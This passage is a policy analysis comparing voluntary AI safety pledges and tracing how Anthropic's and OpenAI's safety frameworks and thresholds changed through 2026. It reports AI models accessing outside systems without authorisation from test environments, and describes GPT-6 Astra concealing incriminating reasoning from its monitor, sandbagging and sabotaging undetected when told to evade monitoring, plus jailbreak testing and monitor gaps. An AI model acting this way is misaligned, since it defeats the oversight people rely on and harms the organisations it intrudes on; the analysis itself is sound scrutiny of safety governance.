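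This is a strong promise, especially because it covers development as well as release. But the company sets the threshold, chooses the mitigations and assesses the remaining risk. It must explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, deployment setting or something else. One company's threshold could be a promise that its model will never run without a filter, which would be easy to check, while another's could be a promise that its model will not give a novice a 10 percent chance of making a pathogen, which would not be.

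The commitments give governments a small role. Companies are to seek their input on thresholds "as appropriate", consider the results of any government evaluations, and share details that are too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate". They give no government the power to veto a threshold, order a test or punish a breach. The commitments mainly refer to "home governments", meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Britain and South Korea announced the pledge, but Britain was home to none of the sixteen companies and South Korea only to Naver and Samsung. The British government might be consulted as one of the "trusted actors" the text also mentions, but it had no special claim on the companies.

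At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These thresholds could have replaced the companies' own numbers and definitions, but the EU Code and SB 53 later left those to developers.

Companies may withhold information about how they carry out the commitments if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The first exception is reasonable, since it lets a company avoid publishing instructions for defeating its filters, for example. The second requires a company to weigh its own trade secrets against everybody else's interest in knowing them, and companies will probably usually decide in favor of secrecy.

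In the revision clause, the signatories say that their "approaches" to meeting three general outcomes may evolve, and that they will give their reasons in public updates. The first outcome is that organisations effectively identify, assess and manage risks. The clause sensibly allows for better methods, and it also allows alternative compliance, because a company can substitute one method for another if both serve the outcome. But the text defines those approaches as everything in its eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy an intolerably risky model. On a literal reading, a company could drop that promise, publish its reasons, and still be following the Seoul commitments. The drafters may not have meant this, but nobody has the authority to rule on what they meant.

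The pledge has no competitor clause, but competitors can affect which models it covers. It applies to "frontier" AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Suppose a company's best model in May can help a novice make a pathogen, and the company holds it back. By November, rivals have built more capable models, and the company's model no longer matches the best. On a literal reading, the pledge no longer covers it, although it could help the novice just as much as in May.

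The Seoul commitments also set a deadline, which the 2023 commitments lacked. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025, and some missed the deadline.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Accord is much shorter than either earlier pledge. The document President Trump published has two pages, one of them for signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

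Six executives signed alongside Trump: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the wording in some detail. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

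1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
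3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The rule about hacking responds to real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar problems. The first layer also covers training, so it applies to unreleased models, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied only to public releases.

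The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But a financial auditor applies accounting standards that the company did not write, while an auditor under the Accord assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company sets the intention. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous virology questions, and the auditor confirms that it stops half, the company passes. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution) that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

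The Accord contains no thresholds, and it had no deadlines when companies signed it. Companies must resolve issues promptly, but they do not promise to stop training or delay a release in the meantime. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for failing to comply, and concluded that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

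The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They also committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. This is firmer than the 2023 pledge, which was to lapse once regulation took effect. They acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not ask Congress for a law.

### The argument over a "morally binding" accord

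Besides calling the Accord morally binding, Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how a company earns trust. Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

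Huang's argument is the most substantial of these. A company whose model breaks into its customers' computers will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to prevent this even without a penalty. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model could give one user useful advice on a pathogen without the others noticing, so they would have no reason to leave before the harm was done.

Critics mostly objected to the word "morally". Newsweek's commentary, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. Safety advocates pointed out that a morally binding agreement is not necessarily enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). They are right, and Trump concedes this in his own description.

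Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, saw a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for an agreeable one, and the Accord does not define "independent" or set any qualifications for auditors.

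The signatories have since agreed to some dates. On 3 December 2026 they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. It has until 31 January 2027 to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

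These dates make the Accord easier to check, since by New Year's Day each company will either have hired an auditor or not. OpenAI may already be close, because it let four outside groups begin evaluating its models and safeguards in November. But the auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist, and the board committee's date is only a target. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years, and still meet every firm deadline.

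The Accord is public, but a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models is not. The White House and leading AI companies agreed on that framework in August 2026 and kept the text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Without the text, outsiders cannot establish a breach. In September, a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked Trump to publish it.

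### How the three compare

| Opening | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | No thresholds | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | No thresholds |
| Who runs the tests | The company and outside experts | The company, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company monitors its models; an outside auditor checks the controls |
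| What may replace a promised measure | Some choice, such as a contest instead of a bounty | Any approach that serves the general outcomes | Each company designs its own controls |
| Who may change the pledge | No revision clause; lapses when similar regulation arrives | The company, which must publish its reasons | The signatories update standards together; no notice period |
| When outsiders find out | A report on each significant release | Framework due by February 2025; later disclosures have exceptions | No duty to publish |

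The Seoul pledge mostly improved on the 2023 one. Companies added thresholds, a promise to stop, a deadline and a duty to explain changes. But they were somewhat less precise about reporting. The 2023 pledge listed what a report on each release should contain, while at Seoul companies promised transparency in more general terms and briefly reaffirmed the older practices.

The Accord is harder to compare with the Seoul commitments because it improves the checking of whatever a company decides to do but requires less of the company. It requires an outside auditor, whereas at Seoul companies only had to consider outside evaluations as appropriate. A board committee must hear the auditor's findings, and since December there have been dates for setting all this up. But the Accord omits the threshold, the promise to hold back a model and any duty to inform the public.

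Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed both texts, and the Accord does not withdraw the Seoul promise. Each company could therefore ask its new auditor to check whether its models stay below the thresholds it published after Seoul, and could publish the result, but neither pledge requires it to do so.

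## How Anthropic's policy changed over nine versions

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes each time, so outsiders can trace how each promise changed. The company now discloses far more about the risks of its models than it did in 2023, but it has greatly weakened its promises to stop training or deploying them. In November 2026 it told investors that it had crossed the policy's most important threshold, the one for automated AI research. Until February 2026, the policy would have barred it from training or deploying a model that crossed this threshold without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold did not in itself require any delay, but a few weeks later Anthropic chose to delay its next model.

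The table sorts the changes using the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the texts of the 2026 versions. A change counts as looser if it makes a duty easier to meet or less likely to arise, even if Anthropic had a good reason for it.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Longer testing interval; autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint; no fixed tests or safety margin | Mostly looser |
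| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, public safety goals, some external review | No unilateral promise to pause | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Adds a second way to reach the AI research threshold | Settles an ambiguity in favour of the harder test | Mostly clarification |
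| 3.2, late April 2026 | Trust can demand external reviews and must approve reviewers | None | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold covers somewhat smaller catastrophes | Same threshold now requires AI to replace rare experts | Mostly looser |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | AI research threshold harder to reach; fewer staff see the full Risk Report | Mostly looser |

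### Relaxed rules, 2024 and 2025

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic later explained that it had defined Levels 2 and 3 in detail but intentionally left Level 4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four instances in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy. Two were the late tests and the weak elicitation. It had also replaced the autonomy-testing tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety margin. It judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

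Anthropic was supposed to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold safety margin, so that a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the danger level. But Anthropic found that it couldn't forecast the effects of further scaling with any confidence, so version 2.0 replaced the margin with an informal estimate of how scaling would change the results. It kept the fourfold trigger for repeating the tests.

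Anthropic promised to track the gaps in its elicitation, and it dealt with the other three shortfalls at least partly by changing the rules. It was open about this, and said it had learned that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Each change is defensible on its own, since requiring a forecast that nobody can make doesn't protect anyone. But a company can always improve its record by rewriting the rules it failed to meet, and an outsider who reads only the current version wouldn't know that it had missed the earlier ones.

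Version 2.0 also demoted a threshold to a "checkpoint". In the first version, a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to obstacles without human help automatically needed Level 3 safeguards. Since October 2024, this ability has instead called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out which threats mattered, and that it no longer thought this level of autonomy needed Level 3. The same version added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, an ability that is arguably closer to the real danger.

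In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below, arguing that thresholds do not come naturally in neat groups. But two months later it activated Level 3 safeguards for the first time, and under the old promise it would probably have needed tests for Level 4 by then.

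Anthropic next changed the policy on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under Level 3. The Level 3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a very capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer requires Anthropic to stop a skilled employee who wants to steal a model for their own purposes.

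Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that Level 3 mainly protects against large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that lets anyone bypass the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible, but an employee who stole a model could post it online, giving large numbers of people access. The timing makes the change look worse. Anthropic had little need to exclude such insiders if it could already stop them, and if it could not, the revision allowed it to release the model on schedule. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could stop them.

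### Dropping the promise to pause

Every version up to 2.2 kept the central promise that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise and introduced the current split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

Its main argument is about collective action. If three developers are close to a dangerous capability and only the careful one pauses, the other two keep going, and the world gets the dangerous models at about the same time as it would have anyway. The least careful companies then set the pace. The careful one loses access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and probably much of its influence over governments. The pause therefore makes the world slightly more dangerous, so promising to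 pause in these circumstances commits the developer to doing harm.

Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the old promise. It cited a report from RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined Levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, and most people wouldn't have noticed. It deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead, because governments might have relied on a promise that the company did not expect to keep.

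The thresholds were also vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that was not enough to show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that paused on evidence like this would struggle to persuade others to pause too.

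The collective-action argument has some merit, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it, and most developers probably see themselves that way. The argument is also strongest against a long pause in a close race, and gives little reason to reject a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic conceded that the situation it was worried about had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company lose a race. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so giving up the promise may set a bad example that other developers follow just as easily.

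Critics have called the change a broken promise. The first policy did promise a pause, as GovAI's analysis confirms. Strictly speaking, though, Anthropic changed the promise rather than breaching it, since it published the new text by the date it took effect and the old text had not required it to hold back a model. The critics still have a point about fairness. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If the pause promise was one of these practices, it helped Anthropic recruit people before Anthropic withdrew it.

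On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, again with awkward timing, it replaced the whole system of thresholds. This avoided the possibility that a later model would need safeguards the company did not have. In its defence, Anthropic was not avoiding paperwork. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required it to write a case about the risks of a misaligned model, and it had already published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 without being obliged to.

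### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Anthropic replaced the promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals, and regular Risk Reports, some of which receive external review. Anthropic states that the Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them: it had launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The first goal required only launching the projects, which is much easier than finishing them, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

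The Risk Reports have been more useful. METR reviewed the first one before Anthropic was obliged to have it reviewed, and METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, which is about as much as a reviewer with no power to stop anything can hope to achieve.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thought it unlikely to bind the company in any important way. He was also sceptical of the Risk Reports at first. But after reading the 186-page August report, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. One alarming example is the subject of The Next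 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Version 3.2 strengthened the new system by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review. The Next Web noted that the Trust had not asked for one by the time of the August report. Version 3.4 slightly weakened the system. Anthropic had promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information had become too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. The number matters because employees who see the full report are best placed to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

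Version 3.3 changed what counts as a dangerous model in biology and chemistry. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has required a model to "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. It is lower in one respect, because the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

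Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. But in August, according to The Next Web, it reported that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors and do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had difficulty defending the claim that its models fell below the threshold, unless it could show that the possible damage was too small. It is hard to take comfort from models staying below a threshold that their developer raised three months earlier, although the practical effect is limited because crossing it mainly commits Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses.

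### One threshold in three wordings

Anthropic also clarified its automated-research threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI as a whole would progress twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant the overall rate of progress.

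These tests are very different. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Their own work would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated this speed-up using a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter about equally, so labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. If algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. She raised this to about tenfold because good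 ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The figures are rough, but a company whose researchers had only doubled their productivity would be far below the threshold.

Version 3.1 also added the alternative test of whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff. It replaced the old baseline, the progress of 2018 to 2024, with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

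In version 3.4 the company required progress to be double that expected rate and also double the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose, using the policy's figures, that progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold gain per year without AI tools, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain, so a ninefold gain is double the expected rate and crosses the threshold in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the old ninefold rate, which is an 81-fold gain per year.

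Anthropic also changed the last condition. Version 3.1 required a trend that "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires one that "seems likely to lead" to it. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

Progress that stays at ninefold is not the runaway self-improvement that the company wants to detect. In some ways version 3.4 returns to a historical baseline like the one in version 3.0, which seems fair. But in the ninefold example AI tools account for half of the company's progress, and many people would want a warning before that point. Anthropic has acknowledged that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible, but it has not yet added any.

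### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

The August 2026 Risk Report applied the new wording. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, and the company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer measure improvement because the models already scored near the top, so the conclusion depended largely on judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

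On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it was less sure than Anthropic that they were below the threshold, which it described as an early warning, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

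A longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the earlier rate was ninefold per year, the new one could be anything from about 17-fold to 729-fold, with 81-fold as the best guess. The best guess is almost exactly on the threshold, and the low end is well short of it.

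Readers can do little to narrow the range. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. This is a better reason than most, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research might well make the race worse. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

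Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She noted that her estimate of a tenfold speed-up in labour was close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff informally reported. People are often bad at judging their own productivity, so the match is at best weak evidence for her estimate.

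Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It amended the prospectus twice in early November, first to state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported that week, and then to state that it had met the threshold. Companies can be legally liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful about what it told investors.

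If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the threshold was crossed nearly four months before the announcement. That delay would not have breached the policy, because Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that its conditions hold. Its duties therefore begin when it reaches that conclusion, which could be months after a model gains the relevant capability.

### What the crossing required and what Anthropic chose to do

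The November determination had three main consequences under version 3.4:

- Anthropic must send any Risk Report that covers such a model to at least one external reviewer, if the public version has significant redactions.
- The report must discuss the crossing and, where relevant, whether the company's protections meet the standard that it recommends for the industry.
- The duties to delay in Appendix A can now apply, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors are being careful.

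The policy now requires external review, which Anthropic had already been doing voluntarily with METR. The August report came out by the middle of the month, and reports can be at most six months apart, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The separate 30-day analysis of a riskier internal model depends on another finding by the company, so crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger it.

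The duties to delay would matter most, but they probably did not apply. Amodei's essay describes a world with "a sizable number" of actors that can build powerful AI, which does not suggest a clear lead. Anthropic would also find it hard to confirm from outside that every relevant competitor was being careful.

Under version 2.2, by contrast, dramatic acceleration of AI progress was the higher of two research thresholds and came with required safeguards. Anthropic would have had to have those safeguards in place or stop. It might have met that requirement, but outsiders would at least have had a specific claim to argue about.

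On 30 November Amodei announced several measures that the policy did not require. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

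Amodei called these actions "voluntary and unilateral". According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. If AI is now advancing twice as fast as before, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have earlier, which is a real sacrifice. The sacrifice can be overstated, though, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working in the meantime and the share price jumped, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan adds that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

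Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed a model on its own is hard to reconcile with its statements earlier in the year. In June it said it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, a month before the delay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

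Amodei has not contradicted the collective-action argument outright, because he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and a six-week delay is much less than a halt. But the delay shows that Anthropic had more options in February than its argument implied. It could have replaced the open-ended promise to pause with a promise of a limited delay, for example six weeks after crossing a major threshold, regardless of what its rivals were doing, but Version 3.0 included no such promise.

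The new measures are not in the policy either. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, but until then Anthropic can end them at any time without breaching or revising any document. Outsiders would notice if it released a new model, but they would probably not notice if it began pretraining in December unless the evaluators who now work inside the company were free to tell them.

Amodei also wants legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is close to the rule Anthropic imposed on itself until February, except that it would apply to all companies and Anthropic could not revise it.

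## What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did when thresholds and deadlines arrived

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and released it 27 days after announcing that conclusion. The threshold had some effect, but OpenAI had not specified beforehand which safeguards the threshold required, so nobody else could check whether the company had met it. The other cases, involving Google, xAI and OpenAI, mostly concern documents that the companies released late or not at all. No company seems to have formally invoked a competitor clause.

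### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When it adopted this rule in April 2025 it had already written standards for the High level, but it left the Critical ones until they were needed, which they were sixteen months later:

- **6 August 2026.** After several days of tests, OpenAI concludes in the evening that it cannot rule out Critical capability.
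- **7 August.** It announces this and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet its new security controls.
- **18 August.** It reports that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is on hold.
- **28 August.** It restarts that run.
- **1 September.** It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra.

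Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new security requirements and was going ahead, but OpenAI kept a significant number of other workloads paused.

Whether this broke the promise depends on how literally it is read. The duty to halt begins when a model reaches the threshold, and in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The duty ends when the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, not when it has built them, and a company could write a specification quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stricter controls in the same post as the warning, so on a literal reading the halt may already have ended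 when the post was published. But the company later described defining its stronger security requirements over several weeks, so they may have been incomplete on 7 August. OpenAI described its new controls in blog posts rather than in a dated standard, and outsiders can't settle the question from those posts.

It is also hard to know how much of the delay the pledge caused. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, including some of Astra's training. A company in that position would probably have paused some training even without a published framework.

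In any case, OpenAI did make a sacrifice. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power spent on running the monitored models, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. But on 28 September, 25 days after Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out some initial guidelines for training and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

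### The safeguards at release

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, on the day it released Astra. The card describes several layers of protection against hacking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and uses a stricter setting for accounts that look risky. A fast classifier scans conversations for dangerous topics and passes suspicious ones to a slower model, which can block the answer. A separate monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop Astra if it seems to be exceeding the user's instructions.

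OpenAI also reserved much of Astra's hacking ability for vetted customers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one test that requested working demonstrations of how to exploit flaws, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests under the default settings and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Security teams need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the restriction also hinders defenders. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks its customers.

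OpenAI disclosed some gaps in the monitoring. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra may do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI did not apply it to one programming interface, Chat Completions, saying that Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the model.

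More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in the reasoning that the monitor reads, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was following instructions, and that in other tests it respected security restrictions better than the previous model. That is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring that works mainly when the model is not trying to evade it is weak protection against a misaligned model.

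Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, and the company says it added defences against them. The Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. The system card summarises the report they relied on. It describes the safeguards to outsiders in fair detail but gives no independent measure of how much protection a Critical model needs.

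OpenAI was more cautious when it classified Astra as Critical. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser. The attack took 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12. OpenAI could have emphasised Irregular's result to justify keeping Astra at High, where no duty to halt applied.

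### What the British test adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published outside evidence about Astra on 1 December. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra is the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rated it Critical as well.

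*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically using about 15 hours and $168 of model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but usually needed 43 hours and $429. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a real company might be somewhat harder to attack.

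AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. This is useful because the rating no longer rests only on tests that OpenAI ran or commissioned. But AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking, so its results provide no evidence about whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had already conceded that the model was dangerous without them. OpenAI's critics would most like to know how hard it is for a determined attacker to get past the safeguards, which Zero Energy was not designed to measure.

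The report also came too late for its readers to influence a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, but published the report about two weeks after that launch and 89 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had wrongly rated GPT-6 Astra as High, the report would have embarrassed the company, but customers would already have been using the model for about three months.

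### Late and missing safety reports

Most of the earlier cases involve the simpler promise to publish safety results when releasing a model. Google and OpenAI made this promise to the White House, and xAI made a vaguer version of it at Seoul. Companies have usually explained a late report by saying that the promise did not yet apply to the release, or did not cover the model at all.

| Model and release date | Safety report | Lag | Explanation |
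|---|---|---|---|
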